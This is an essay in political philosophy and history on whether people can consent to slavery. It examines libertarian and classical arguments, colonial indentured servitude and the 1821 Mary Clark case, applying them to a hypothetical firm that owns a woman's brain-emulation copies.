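Frederick would allow slavery for a fixed term but not for life. He thinks each person has to discover what sort of life will fulfil them, and can do this only by guessing and trying it out. Serving a master might fulfil some people. He imagines an anxious person who finds making decisions unbearable, and a weak-willed one who wants to serve devotedly but knows he would quit when the work became hard. Frederick does not know whether such people exist, but since they might, he thinks others must not stop them from finding out whether slavery would fulfil them.

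He rejects lifelong contracts for the same reason. Someone who enjoys slavery at 25 may hate it at 40, and a permanent contract would prevent them from correcting the mistake. He therefore proposes renewable terms of up to about five years, during which the owner could compel obedience but the criminal law would forbid killing the slave. He rejects a right to quit because it would make the arrangement "play-acting", and because weak-willed slaves would leave just when they most needed to be made to stay.

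But a person can also discover her mistake in the second month. Most people could avoid being trapped this way by trying a life of service while remaining free to leave, although Frederick accepts the harm as short and unavoidable. Only someone who needs to be unable to leave would require an enforceable contract. Frederick would therefore let owners hold some unwilling people for nearly five years for the sake of others who may not exist. An owner who controls what a slave reads and whom she meets could also use those years to influence her decision about renewing.

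### Would a state that enforced such contracts be liberal?

Freeman argues that libertarians like Nozick are not liberals. For a liberal, certain basic rights make someone a free and independent person, so nobody can take them away, and even the holder cannot trade them away. If all rights are property, people can sell their liberty. One person could then end up owning everyone else, and libertarians would have to accept this as just if all the sales were voluntary.

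Freeman also denies that a slavery contract is a private matter between two adults. If it were, either of them could end it. A binding contract requires everyone else to respect the owner's claim and the state to enforce it against a person who wants to leave. Libertarians might answer that refusing to enforce this agreement undermines all others. Freeman replies that courts already refuse to enforce contracts to kill people without undermining ordinary contracts.

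Libertarians have responded to Freeman in opposite ways. In a reply with the same main title, *Illiberal Libertarians*, Block accepts that libertarianism is not liberal and adds "and a good thing too". *Liberal Libertarians* objects that Freeman confuses liberty with absolute rights of property and contract, which a libertarian need not accept. Liberals and libertarians are also less sharply divided than Freeman's title suggests, since Feinberg, as Freeman admits, is an exception among liberals. Freeman's point about enforcement, which is close to Ten's, is stronger than his point that libertarianism is not liberal.

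### Did Ana own her copies?

If Ana's copies are new people, self-ownership counts against her contract. Each copy owns herself from the moment she starts running, for the same reason Ana owns herself. Just after his remark about slavery, Nozick says there are things individuals may choose for themselves but "no one may choose for another". He also says that if everyone contracted out of his voluntary framework, it would start working again when the next generation came of age, so he evidently did not think parents could sign away their children's freedom.

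Block's reply to the legal scholar Randy Barnett leads to the same result. Barnett had objected that a master might order a slave to attack a third person. Block answers, following Locke, that nobody can transfer more power than he has. The seller had no right to attack anyone, so the buyer does not acquire one. Ana had no right to command other people, so by the same principle the firm cannot have bought one from her.

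The firm might reply that Ana owned the copies because they were made from her brain. Libertarians commonly hold that people own what they produce. But if producing a person were enough to own one, parents would own their children, and almost nobody would own themselves. Ana also did little of the work. The firm scanned her and ran the software, so on this theory it might own the copies without her contract.

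Ana may well have owned the scan. A stored file that nobody runs is not yet a person who can be wronged, so perhaps she could sell it like any other recording. But once the firm runs it, there is a person whose rights limit what the firm may do with its property. Nozick gives the example of a knife, which its owner has no right to leave in someone else's chest.

If the copies are Ana, the firm has a better case, because the person who signed the contract is the one who serves. It does not matter that the copies never receive the money, because the father in Block's example does not keep his either. Frederick would still reject the contract because it has no end date, but he might allow the firm to hold her copies for five years.

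Self-ownership would let a copy refuse to work, but it would not give her a right to the computer she runs on. The firm owns that computer, and a strict libertarian could say that the firm may stop running her whenever it likes, much as a landlord may end a tenancy.

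## Can a person be owned by consent, or is the contract impossible?

Mill and Nozick disagreed about whether a free society should let people sell themselves, but neither doubted that such a sale was possible. Other philosophers have argued that it is impossible, whatever the price or terms, because the seller cannot hand over what the buyer is paying for.

People who call the contract impossible may be making any of three claims:

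- *The status is contradictory.* An owned person is like a square circle, so no court could uphold the contract even if it wanted to.
- *The status is possible but unjust.* Courts could uphold the contract, as many of them upheld slavery, but they should not.
- *The contract is only unenforceable.* People may sign it and live by it, but no court will make an unwilling worker stay.

Block tests the claim that slavery contracts are logically impossible against Rothbard's view that it is fortunate the law refuses to enforce a promise of lifelong obedience. Block points out that nobody would call it fortunate that judges refuse to enforce the sale of a square circle, since no judge could enforce one. If judges can choose whether to enforce slavery contracts, the objection to these contracts cannot rest on logic alone.

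### A power over life that nobody has

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1690) that nobody can give another person more power than he has himself. He believed that human lives belong to God, so a man has no right to end his own life when he likes and cannot give that right to a master. Because Locke defined slavery as absolute and arbitrary power over someone, including the power to kill him, he concluded that no contract could make a man a slave.

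Locke nevertheless accepted something close to voluntary slavery. He knew that people in ancient Israel and elsewhere had sold themselves, but he said it was only into "drudgery", because their masters could not kill them at will. He also thought that an aggressor captured in a just war had forfeited his life, so the captor could spare him and keep him as a slave. Locke therefore believed that a person could become a slave through crime but not through consent.

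The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius shared Locke's belief about God, yet held that a man may enslave himself to anyone he likes. In *The Value of Methodological Pluralism in the Study of Locke on Slavery*, Olsthoorn and Van Apeldoorn (2021) explain that this was consistent because Grotius denied that masters have the power of life and death over their slaves. He and the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf held that the master gained only a right to the slave's perpetual service. Olsthoorn and Van Apeldoorn's *'This Man is My Property'* (2022) points out that this arrangement is the same as the drudgery Locke allowed. In 1754 Thomas Rutherforth used Locke's premise to reach the opposite conclusion. Nobody may dispose of his own life, he reasoned, so slavery cannot include a right to dispose of the slave's life, and a man can therefore consent to it.

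Olsthoorn and Van Apeldoorn conclude that Locke's argument is weaker than people suppose, because few defenders of absolute power wanted the power it rules out. The most likely exception is Thomas Hobbes, who held that a sovereign does no injustice to innocent subjects by putting them to death. The argument also depends on Locke's theology. Block accepts the rule that nobody can transfer more power than he has, but he thinks people own their lives, so for him the rule does not prevent the sale.

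Locke's argument would strike out the firm's right to delete Ana's copies and leave the rest of her contract in place. That is a worse result for an emulation than for a human being, because software need not grow old and perpetual service could last for as long as somebody paid for the hardware. Locke also thought that a captive who found slavery worse than death could always resist his master and die. An emulation cannot escape this way if her owner keeps an archive copy, because the owner can start her again.

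### A sale with no price and no second party

Rousseau answers Grotius in the chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762) called *Slavery*. He says that to alienate one's liberty is either to give it away or to sell it, and that nobody in his right mind gives himself away for nothing. But a man cannot sell himself either, because a master who owns everything the slave has owns the price as soon as he has paid it. The slave also has no rights left with which to hold the master to the bargain.

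Block has three replies. The seller can pass the money to someone else, such as his child's doctor, before the master asks for it back. The contract can also forbid the master to ask. Finally, Block argues that if the seller took neither precaution, the bargain was foolish but violated nobody's rights.

The first reply works. In the second, Block concedes more than he needs to, because a clause that restrains the master protects the slave only if the slave can complain to a court when the master breaks it, and someone who can do that still has a legal right. Block admits that this would not be "full" slavery. Rousseau's argument therefore rules out only a total sale in which the seller hopes to benefit from the payment himself.

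Copying would avoid even that problem. The firm owns Ana's copies but not Ana, so it has no claim on her million dollars and she is free to spend it. The copies are in the position Rousseau describes, because they owe the firm everything and receive nothing.

In *The Science of Right*, Kant says that every human being has one innate right, freedom, which he defines as independence from the compulsory will of another. This right makes each person his own master. Kant thinks that nobody can give up this status by contract, because only a person can have duties under a contract. If a contract made someone a thing, he could no longer owe his master obedience, which is the duty the contract was meant to create.

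Kant's argument that a slavery contract loses one of its parties shows that a slave has no duty to obey, but a buyer who can force obedience may not need that duty. When people leave their bodies to medical schools, the gift is complete even though the donor is dead by the time the school collects the body. The master could likewise regard the sale as complete once he has paid. Kant could answer that a corpse is a thing, whereas a slave is a person whom the law calls a thing. This is a better argument, but it no longer depends on the contract losing one of its parties.

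*Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* (2024) also quotes a simpler objection from Kant. He argued that a master who may use someone's powers as he pleases may use them up, until the slave dies or despairs, as happened on the sugar islands. This objection is about injustice, and it would be just as strong if slavery involved no contradiction. In a 1793 essay, Kant allowed that a man could lose his standing as his own master through his own crime, so he, like Locke, objected to the way a seller would become a slave.

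### How slavery came to mean something involuntary

"Voluntary slave" now sounds like a contradiction to many people. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* attributes this partly to translators and partly to the campaign against the slave trade.

In classical Latin, *servus* meant a person legally owned by another, but by the late Middle Ages it suggested bondage or voluntary service. Medieval writers also used *sclavus*, which originally meant a Slav. Because raiders often seized Slavs for sale, the word came to suggest violent capture, and English took "slave" from it in the late thirteenth century. Renaissance scholars returned to classical Latin, which lacked *sclavus*. By the end of the seventeenth century, English translators regularly rendered *servus* as "slave", so one word covered both captives and people who had agreed to serve. Pufendorf used the same Latin word for both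 kinds of slavery, but his translators distinguished "perfect slavery" in war from "imperfect slavery" by agreement.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that the common law did not support absolute slavery but did recognise contracts for perpetual service, which he compared to a long apprenticeship. In the *Somerset* case of 1772, the lawyer William Davy called it the most absurd of contradictions for a man to sell himself as a slave.

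In 1785 Cambridge University offered a prize for an essay on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, who won it and became a leading abolitionist, began by dividing slavery into voluntary and involuntary kinds. He likened people who had contracted to serve to English servants, and treated people seized by force as slaves in the proper sense. This let abolitionists attack a practice that almost nobody could defend, and they did not have to argue about contracts.

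But a definition cannot show that a contract is wrong. If slaves are unwilling by definition, someone who signs becomes a slave only when she tries to leave, and we still have to ask whether her owner may stop her. The definition also excludes people who agreed to terrible conditions because they had no better option, so they miss out on the help available to slaves. A firm could use the same definition to describe Ana's copies as staff.

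### Can anyone hand over a will?

Rothbard's argument is partly about this definition. He says that a worker who obeys his master willingly is not yet a slave, and that if the worker changes his mind and the master uses force, the slavery is no longer voluntary. Rothbard also argues that people cannot transfer their wills. I can give you control of my car by giving you the car, but I cannot give you my will, because I am "stuck" with control over my own mind and body. A promise of lifelong obedience therefore transfers nothing, and Rothbard thinks the law should treat it as a mere promise.

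Block replies that a master needs only the right to use force on the slave's body, not the slave's will. In *Rejoinder to Kinsella on Ownership and the Voluntary Slave Contract*, Block (2023) agrees that nobody can transfer a will. But he argues that the seller gives up the right to object when the master beats or kills him, and that people can give up rights by signing an agreement.

This is a good reply to Rothbard. The libertarian legal theorist Stephan Kinsella agrees with Rothbard that slavery contracts are unenforceable, but he accepts that someone can be a slave without losing his will, just as prisoners keep their wills in captivity. He therefore offers two other arguments against enforcing these contracts.

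One argument against the contract is based on how ownership begins. A field or a stick was once unowned, and whoever acquired it can abandon or sell it. But people don't acquire their own bodies, because they would already need a body to do the acquiring. Kinsella bases a person's ownership of their body on their direct control over it, and concludes that people have the right to sell only things they have acquired.

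Block answers that it does not matter how ownership arose. He also gives the example of a police dog that still obeys its old handler after the handler sells it to a neighbour. The neighbour owns the dog even though the handler has the best control over it. Kinsella is right that owning something does not imply a right to sell it, which is enough to defeat Block's claim that whoever cannot sell himself does not fully own himself. But Kinsella has not shown that people cannot give up what they never acquired. A kidney donor, for example, can give away an organ that has been part of her since birth.

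Kinsella's other argument is that a person's most recent word on consent is the one that counts. If a woman lets a man kiss her at the end of forty-nine dates and says no at the end of the fiftieth, her earlier consent does not entitle him to kiss her. By the same rule, a master may not use force on a slave who now objects. Block says that the contract prevents the slave from changing his mind, but Kinsella calls this circular because it assumes that such a contract is binding, which is the point in dispute.

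Block could make the same charge in reply. The slave's latest word settles the matter only if the slave still owns his body, and Block thinks the slave has sold it. Neither man can prove his case from premises that the other accepts. But Block wants to permit violence against someone who is protesting, so he should have to give a further reason, and the only one he has is the contract.

He does have one hard case, in which a tightrope walker hires a man to hold a net beneath him and the man starts to leave halfway through the performance. Surely someone may make the man stay. Kinsella has allowed something similar for a soldier who deserts at a time of danger, because the desertion may physically harm others. The same reason applies to the man with the net, but only until the performer is safe, so it would not justify holding anyone for life.

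Kinsella goes beyond refusing to enforce the contract. He says that if a community did enforce such contracts, outsiders would be justified in sneaking in to free a slave, though not in going to war. He calls the slave's position unjust, although he thinks someone who signed knowingly has a weak claim on other people's concern.

### Why a hired criminal is still guilty

Ellerman's *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery* gives a different reason for thinking that the seller keeps something he has promised to hand over. Ellerman traces the argument to the Reformation, when Martin Luther wrote that nobody else could believe or disbelieve for him. The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson turned this into a general test in a book published posthumously in 1755. People can transfer a right only if the transfer can take effect and some human good may require it. Goods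 and labour pass the test. Private judgement fails because no man can change his "sentiments, judgments, and inward affections" to suit somebody else.

Ellerman's own version starts with a crime:

1. A man hires another to commit a robbery, and they agree that the hired man will be only a tool in his employer's hands.
2. When the police catch them, the court holds both responsible, because the hired man knew what he was doing and chose to do it.
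3. The agreement therefore did not transfer his responsible agency. All he could do was obey, and obeying was his own act.
4. The same is true of lawful work. A slave who picks cotton under orders is still deciding and acting.
5. A slavery contract nevertheless gives the slave the legal status of a thing.
6. The status contradicts the facts, so the contract is void, however sincerely the slave consented.

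This mismatch was explicit in American slave law. Ellerman quotes a judge from before the Civil War who held that slaves were persons when they committed crimes but things for the purpose of civil acts. Ellerman makes the same argument about coverture, since a woman was as able to manage her own affairs after her wedding as before it.

Block thinks a gunman can sell even his responsibility for a shooting, if his boss agrees to be punished in his place. But this transfers only the punishment, and the gunman is still responsible for firing the gun. Block's better reply is that a slavery contract need not transfer responsibility, since it concerns only what the master may do.

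The first four steps are convincing, and they show that the seller can never deliver what the contract describes. The weak point is the move from the fifth step to the sixth. The law uses many helpful fictions, such as treating a company as a person and an adopted child as if she had been born to her new parents, and nobody thinks adoption is void for this reason. Ellerman has to explain what is wrong with this particular fiction, and the natural answer, that it takes away a responsible adult's rights, is a claim about justice.

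A legislature could also remove the mismatch by declaring that slaves are persons, answerable for their crimes, who must obey their masters for life. This is roughly what Grotius had in mind, and it involves no fiction. Ellerman can condemn such a law only by arguing that commanding someone's labour already treats them as a thing. That argument also applies to ordinary employment, so many people who reject slavery do not accept it.

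### When the owner can rewrite the will

Hutcheson, Rothbard and Ellerman all rely on the fact that a human slave still makes her own decisions, even when a master orders, threatens or persuades her. An emulation's owner, however, might be able to change how the emulation makes decisions. Ellerman recognizes that technology could undermine his argument. He imagines a brain implant that lets a customer take over someone's body by flipping a switch, and a drug that turns a person into a part-time zombie, and he says that such devices really would deprive people of their personhood temporarily. Block, borrowing an idea from Kinsella, suggests a pill that permanently removes the will. He adds that if only the lack of such a pill prevents the transfer, the obstacle is technical and not philosophical.

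But even complete control would probably not be a transfer of Ana's will. Suppose the firm replaces the decision-making parts of a copy of Ana with a program that follows its orders. If the copy is no longer conscious, the firm has destroyed a person and kept some software, which is not the same as acquiring her will. If she is still conscious but can no longer affect what she does, she is a prisoner, and the firm has no more acquired her will than someone who gags a man acquires his voice. Kant's point also applies to the first case, since nobody is left who could owe the firm her service.

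A smaller edit is harder to deal with. The firm might make a copy slightly keener to please and less inclined to think about leaving. She would still reason, remember her life as Ana and understand her orders, so the edit would not have destroyed her. If the firm told her to commit a fraud and she did it, she would know what she was doing. We would still blame the firm more than an ordinary employer who gave the same order, because it had made her willing. Some of her responsibility would move to her owner, which does not happen when a man hires a robber.

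Rothbard's argument is weaker for an uploaded worker. He says that a worker cannot give up his will because it may later change and reject the arrangement, but the firm could watch for the first signs of such a change in an upload and reverse it. Hutcheson's test has the same problem, because an owner could alter the upload's sentiments and inward affections to suit itself. Only his requirement that the transfer serve some human good still protects her.

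Kinsella's theory also fits emulations badly. If direct control makes a person the owner of her body, a copy has a weak claim to the computer she runs on, which the firm bought and can switch off. Once the firm can edit her, it also has much direct control over her mind. His rule that the most recent consent prevails would protect her only until the firm edited her to say yes, unless consent produced this way does not count.

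Oddly, Block has the better principle for this case. Arguing against Kinsella, he imagines a hypnotist who takes control of your body without permission. Block says the hypnotist is a trespasser and you still own yourself, just as you do when you are asleep. By this reasoning, the firm cannot gain a right to a copy's mind just by being able to control it. Block would allow that right to be sold, but the firm would have to buy it from someone entitled to sell it. If the copies are new people, Ana was not entitled to sell the rights to their minds.

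So a slave whose owner can edit her is a coherent idea. We can easily describe a copy who thinks and feels as a person does while somebody else adjusts what she wants. The case against owning her has to be that it is unjust. If it is, refusing to enforce the contract is not enough, because the firm can hold a copy without a court's help. She would need a law that forbade the firm to edit her into obedience, whatever Ana had signed.

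## What happened when people could sell themselves into bondage?

For several centuries, people signed away their freedom, and many of their contracts survive. The largest and best-documented case is indentured servitude in Britain's American colonies. It was milder than self-sale because, according to the economist David Galenson in *The Market Evaluation of Human Capital* (1981), the buyer got the servant's labour and not the person.

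### Passage in exchange for years

In the early seventeenth century, passage from England to America cost about £6. Galenson's *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* (1984) compares this with English wages in 1620, when an unskilled labourer in full-time work earned £10 to £15 a year and a skilled one £15 to £25. Living costs took most of that, so few poor people could save the fare. They could not easily borrow it either, because a lender in London had no cheap way to collect from someone in Virginia.

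The indenture solved this problem by making the borrower's labour the security for the loan. Before sailing, the servant signed a contract to serve a merchant, or whoever bought the contract, for a set number of years in a named colony. The merchant carried the servant across the Atlantic and sold the contract to a planter or farmer. The buyer provided food and lodging during the term and, at the end, "freedom dues", which might be clothes, goods, land or money.

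Indentured servants usually served four to seven years, according to Jensen's *Indentured Servants* (1955). A Virginia census of 1624–25 counted 487 servants among 1,227 people. The American Philosophical Society's *What is Indentured Servitude?* estimates that about half of eighteenth-century migrants from Britain, Ireland and the rest of Europe came to North America as indentured servants. For white migrants to the Chesapeake, the region around Virginia and Maryland, estimates for the whole colonial period range from half to two-thirds, according to Righi's *The Right of Petition* (2010).

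Many German migrants used a variant called the redemptioner system, which began in the 1720s. A redemptioner sailed first and promised to pay after arriving, usually within two weeks. If he could not find the money, he had to find a master who would pay the debt in return for a term of service. Nobody owned his contract when he reached port, so he could try to bargain with several buyers. But some passage agreements restricted his search, and if he found no master in time, the captain sold him like any other servant.

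Working off a £6 fare could take four years because most of a servant's work went toward their own upkeep. *Does Bound Labour Have To Be Coerced Labour?* (Grubb, 1997) gives a breakdown for German servants in Pennsylvania. About 80% of each year's work paid for the servant's living expenses and 7% for the freedom dues, which left 13% to repay the passage. At that rate, four years of service repaid a debt worth about half a year's work.

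### What the contracts reveal about bargaining

Servants owed roughly the same sum because the fare was the same for everyone. Galenson reasoned in a 1981 study that if merchants competed for recruits, a more productive servant should have repaid the debt sooner and so signed for fewer years. He tested this on two collections of contracts from English courts, covering 812 servants in 1683–84 and 3,187 in 1718–59. Adults nearly always served four years, so he compared the terms of servants under 21. The table shows how much each characteristic changed the term when the others stayed the same.

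| Characteristic | 1683–84 | 1718–59 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 instead of 20 | 26 months longer | 26 months longer |
| Skilled trade instead of none | 9 months shorter | About 4 months shorter |
| Able to sign their name | 7 months shorter | 1 month shorter |
| Female | 18 months shorter | 2 months shorter |

The later premium for literacy may have been small because literate servants had become common. The share who could sign rose from 35% to 67% between the two collections.

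Galenson also used the lengths of the contracts to estimate what servants earned for their masters. He assumed that delivering a servant cost £10 and that buyers discounted future income at 10% a year. The contract lengths then imply that an unskilled boy who signed at 15 produced about £2 a year more than his keep cost, averaged over his term, and took about seven years to cover the cost of delivering him. A man who signed at 20 produced about £2.70 a year more than his keep cost and took just under five years. Because these estimates assume a competitive market, they aren't evidence that the market was competitive.

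Prices in the colonies are a separate check on whether terms had already adjusted for each servant's value. If they had, the contracts should have sold for similar amounts. Records survive from only two auctions of English servants, in Virginia and Barbados around 1637, where 124 people were sold in total. The typical price at both was 500 pounds of tobacco for men and women alike. Two free passengers on the Virginia ship had each paid 450 pounds of tobacco for the same voyage, so the merchant's margin was fairly small. *The Market for Indentured Immigrants* (Grubb, 1985) likewise found from later auctions in Philadelphia that competition among recruiters in Europe had removed most of the expected differences in price.

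Some servants bargained over their workload as well as their length of service. A servant in Virginia could have a clause added limiting how much tobacco he had to tend, according to a history reproduced by Dinsmore Documentation. In 1759 a 22-year-old accountant named James Corss agreed to serve four years in Antigua but "thought it hard to serve so long", and the planter excused him from the last year.

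Servants also got shorter terms for going to worse places. The West Indies had higher death rates and harsher work than the mainland, and little land for freed servants. In Galenson's later collection, a servant bound for Antigua served about eight months less than a similar one bound for Maryland. When sugar prices were high and planters wanted more workers, terms in the islands fell by up to five months.

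Abramitzky and Braggion (2006), in *Migration and Human Capital*, asked whether the same kinds of people went to the mainland and the West Indies. Merchants could see whether a recruit was strong and healthy, but clerks did not record this. Abramitzky and Braggion estimated these qualities from the length of the terms in 2,066 contracts. A servant whose term was shorter than his recorded characteristics would predict probably had other qualities that merchants valued. The study found that the mainland got servants who were better than average in these respects, and the West Indies got worse ones.

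This suggests that Galenson's comparison understates the reward for going to the islands, because weaker servants went there and still got shorter terms. But the contracts do not show who chose the destination. Strong recruits may have refused to go to Antigua, or merchants may have sent recruits there because they could not sell them elsewhere.

Redemptioners had less time to bargain, and contemporaries accused the trade of exploiting them. Grubb's *The Auction of Redemptioner Servants, Philadelphia, 1771–1804* (1988) tested that accusation with 4,455 German and British contracts. On average, servants' compensation equalled that of free local workers. Terms were longer when the master promised schooling or training, and servants from more productive groups negotiated shorter ones. Grubb concludes that competition among buyers made up for the migrants' limited ability to search for a master.

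However, a servant also gave his master the right to beat him moderately and to decide when he rested. If free workers would have demanded extra pay to accept these terms, a servant who earned the same as a free worker got a worse deal. Grubb notes that free workers may have earned a premium for bearing the risk of unemployment, which could offset this difference.

These studies are good evidence that some people can bargain over the terms of their own bondage. But they measure the price people got when they signed, and even a fair price doesn't show whether they still wanted to be there in the third year, which was Mill's question.

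### After the ship landed

English courts recorded these contracts partly to protect servants from being kidnapped and merchants from false charges of kidnapping. Victims are therefore probably scarce in the data economists have studied. Kidnapping was common enough to get its own word, "Barbadosized", after the island where many victims ended up.

Some servants arrived without a written contract, and colonial law set how long they had to serve. A Virginia act of 1658, reprinted in *Primary Sources*, set a term of four years for those over 16 and required those under 15 to serve until they were 21. A boy who arrived at 12 therefore had to serve nine years, whether or not he had agreed to it.

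Many servants died before their release. The Immigrant Servants Database calls the first year in the Chesapeake the "seasoning", which killed many newcomers. The American Philosophical Society cites an estimate that even in the healthier Philadelphia region, new migrants died at 1.7 times the rate of residents. The society also reports that only about one servant in seven became a landowner in the Delaware Valley.

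Masters could also gain extra years of service. A court in York County, Virginia, made Jane Tomson serve her master another year because she had given birth. Servants could not marry during their terms, so any child was illegitimate, and the mother had to make up for lost work. Macmillan's *The Rigors of Servitude* describes a servant, Richard Higby, who got six extra years for killing three hogs, which is longer than most adults served to pay for their passage across the Atlantic.

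Servants who ran away also had to serve extra time. A Virginia act of 1643 set this at double the time they had been away, and second offenders were to be branded on the cheek with the letter R. The act made some allowance for servants whose masters had treated them badly. An act of 1662 described enslaved Black people who ran away as "incapable of making satisfaction by addition of time". Extra time can punish only someone who expects to be released, so masters had to control slaves by other means.

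The harshness had an economic cause. An apprentice typically provided his side of the bargain first, as money from his family or as cheap labour, and got his training later, so he had a reason to stay. An indentured servant got the most expensive part of the bargain, the voyage, before doing any work. Grubb compares the servant to a driver who supports speed limits but would like to break them. Each servant might have gained by running away, but if all of them could have done so, nobody would have lent them the fare.

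This is a better argument for enforcing such contracts than Block's example of the dying child, because it applied to hundreds of thousands of real people. But it supports only enough enforcement to get the loan repaid. It does not justify the six years for three hogs, which had nothing to do with the price of passage.

Servants could take their masters to court, and they often won. Righi cites the historian Christine Daniels, who found that servants won 86.5% of their cases in the courts of two Maryland counties between 1652 and 1797. They most often complained that a master had kept them past the end of the term, withheld their freedom dues or failed to provide promised training. In York County, Mary Clark won 35 shillings from a master who had refused to pay her dues.

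Righi read 38 years of York County records and found that servants seldom sued their masters, though they usually won when they did. This doesn't show that most wronged servants got justice, since those with weak cases or frightening masters may never have petitioned. Servants more often appeared in court because they had run away or had a child. Skilled servants did best in court, while unskilled convicts, whom Britain shipped over in large numbers after 1718, received most of the punishments.

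### Why the system ended

European servitude had almost disappeared from the United States by the 1830s, and historians disagree about why. Galenson's 1984 article emphasises the cost of the voyage relative to what migrants could afford. Fares from Britain fell sharply in the early nineteenth century, and a family that could save the fare had little reason to give up its freedom for years. Boyd (2019), in *The Crisis of 1816/17*, points to a disastrous wave of German migration, after which European governments and ports turned away passengers who could not pay in advance.

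*The End of European Immigrant Servitude in the United States* (Grubb, 1994) argues that better ways of financing migration replaced servitude, and that chance events determined only when it ended. It rejects explanations based on falling fares, legal restrictions or lack of demand. Grubb's account and Boyd's can both be partly right, since the crisis may have abruptly ended a system that was already losing customers.

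The economists who argue that a ban on self-sale stops poor people from borrowing against their labour are right that bondage can provide credit when nothing else does. But on Grubb's explanation, servants seem to have wanted the voyage and accepted bondage to pay for it, and they stopped selling themselves once they could pay another way.

Indenture returned after the abolition of slavery in the Caribbean, this time for Asian workers, and remained legal until 1917. About 775,000 Indians and Chinese went to the West Indies and South America under indenture in the nineteenth century. By comparison, some 45 million Europeans crossed to the Americas as free migrants between 1846 and 1920.

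### Selling oneself to survive

Indentured servants sold a few years of labour to get somewhere better. In many other societies, people sold themselves because they were destitute. The sixth-century *Institutes* of the Roman emperor Justinian, which Ellerman quotes, list three ways to be a slave: being born to a slave mother, being captured, and, for a free person over 20, letting oneself be sold to share the price. The wording suggests that the rule may have been aimed at swindlers as much as at the poor, since a man who took his share and then proved he was free would have cheated the buyer.

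In Russia, a collection of laws first compiled in 1016 listed self-sale as a route into slavery. Russian had one word, *kholopstvo*, for many degrees of bondage. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* explains that by the early modern period, most people in *kholopstvo* had entered it by contract, either for a limited time or until the master died. They also had certain rights. Some historians therefore hesitate to call them slaves.

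The same article describes people in south-western India in the early nineteenth century who bound themselves to lifelong service in return for their wedding expenses. Their masters could mortgage their services but never sell them. Medieval Scottish law was stricter, because a free man could give up his liberty in court but could not recover it in his lifetime.

These cases show that self-sale can be a stable legal institution, but also why consent to it is hard to interpret. Someone who chooses bondage over starvation has made a real choice, and an outsider who cancels the contract may leave him to starve. But his choice shows only that he preferred bondage to starving, and it would have looked just as voluntary if the master had offered half as much food.

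Limits on the term of bondage were valuable even to people with no bargaining power. A Russian who sold himself because of a bad year could later be free again if his bondage ended with his master's death.

### Free people who could choose a master

In the 1850s, at least six American states passed laws that let free Black people voluntarily become slaves, according to a history that Ellerman quotes. Louisiana passed its law in 1859, the year Mill published *On Liberty*. It let free people of colour choose a master and become slaves for life.

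On paper, these laws permitted the sale that Nozick thought a free society would allow, but only for Black people, and in states that were making it harder for them to live there in freedom. Since 1806, Virginia had required newly freed slaves to leave within a year, and in 1859 Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave by the start of 1860. A free man whose wife was a slave on a nearby farm might then be able to stay near her only by becoming someone's slave himself.

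Vandenberg and Block defend the rich man who buys a desperate father on the grounds that he did not cause the child's illness. That defense does not apply to a state that threatened people with expulsion and then offered slavery as a way to avoid it, because the state created the danger. A signature obtained this way is evidence of how much someone feared exile, but it is almost no evidence of whether slavery suited them.

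If a legislature had wanted only to respect these people's choices, it could have let them stay as free residents and seen how many still asked to be enslaved.

### Ana's copies and the date of release

Ana's contract, unlike an indenture, has no end date. Suppose a copy's work is worth 100 dollars a day and running her costs 80. If the copy were an indentured servant who owed only the 1,000 dollars the firm paid Ana for her, she would repay it in 50 days at 20 dollars a day. Repaying her share of the cost of the scan might take some weeks or months more, but not a lifetime.

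The firm could try to keep each copy in debt by charging her for her own creation and upkeep. Pufendorf defended hereditary slavery similarly, arguing that a master fed a slave's child for years before the child could work, and that the child's later labour did little more than repay this expense. By that reasoning, anyone who creates a dependent person can charge her for costs she never agreed to.

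Bargaining would not help the copies either. Servants with useful skills went free sooner. But if Ana is a brilliant engineer, competition between firms would raise her fee without shortening the service of the copies who do the engineering or otherwise improving their terms.

A freed servant could leave the plantation with a new suit and look for a job, but a freed copy would also need hardware to run on. Her dues would have to include that hardware, or enough money to rent it while she looked for work.

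Servants had some power even before their release because they could run away. Costa suggests that some runaways in colonial Virginia used flight to negotiate. In 1662 a master in Lancaster County agreed to take a year off a servant's term. Whatever the contract said, a planter who overworked his servants risked losing one at harvest, and perhaps the crop too. Ana's copies run on the firm's machines, so they cannot make this threat. A right to sue like Mary Clark's would help them only if they could reach someone outside the firm.

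## How do courts treat people who have signed away the right to quit?

American judges usually hold that someone who has signed away the right to quit may owe money for leaving but can't be forced to stay. One of the earliest full explanations of this rule comes from an 1821 Indiana case about a Black woman named Mary Clark.

### Mary Clark's twenty years

Benjamin Harrison bought Clark as a slave in Kentucky in 1814, according to court papers that the State of Indiana cites. The next year he took her to the Indiana Territory, where slavery was officially illegal, and put her under a 30-year indenture. In October 1816 she signed a new one, promising to serve G. W. Johnston of Vincennes as a housemaid for 20 years. When she later asked a local court to free her, Johnston produced the indenture and the court sent her back to him.

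Indiana's constitution banned involuntary servitude. On appeal in *Case of Clark*, Judge Holman thought Clark was now obviously serving against her will, since she was asking for her release. But Johnston could argue that the law should still treat her service as voluntary, because she had agreed to all 20 years in advance. Holman accepted that she had been a free woman and had signed willingly. That assumption was generous, given that a slaveholder had brought her to Indiana, but it means his decision does not depend on any flaw in her consent.

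Holman began with the ordinary rule that courts do not order people to carry out contracts for personal service. He wrote that anyone who loses a lawsuit resents having to perform for the winner, but a servant would have to do it for years, under the winner's supervision and command. He thought this would be as degrading as "absolute slavery".

Johnston, however, had asked the court only to refuse to help Clark leave, not to make her work. Holman replied that letting a master compel performance himself would be even worse than having officers of justice do it after a hearing. The court would not force Clark to serve, so it would not leave Johnston free to force her by "the law of the strong" either.

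Holman said the law presumed that Clark was willing as long as she served without complaint, but that once she went to court, nothing she had signed could override her objection. Kinsella later defended the same rule against Block, that a person's most recent statement about consent is the one that counts. Holman could rely on the constitution and on what it is like to live under such a master, so he did not have to settle who owned Clark's body. The court set her free with about 15 years left on her indenture.

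### Fifteen dollars and 136 days

The Thirteenth Amendment (1865) banned slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States, except as punishment for a crime. It binds private people as well as governments. In 1867 Congress passed the Peonage Act, which cancelled every law or custom that held people to "voluntary or involuntary service" as peons to pay off a debt. The Act also made holding someone in peonage a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

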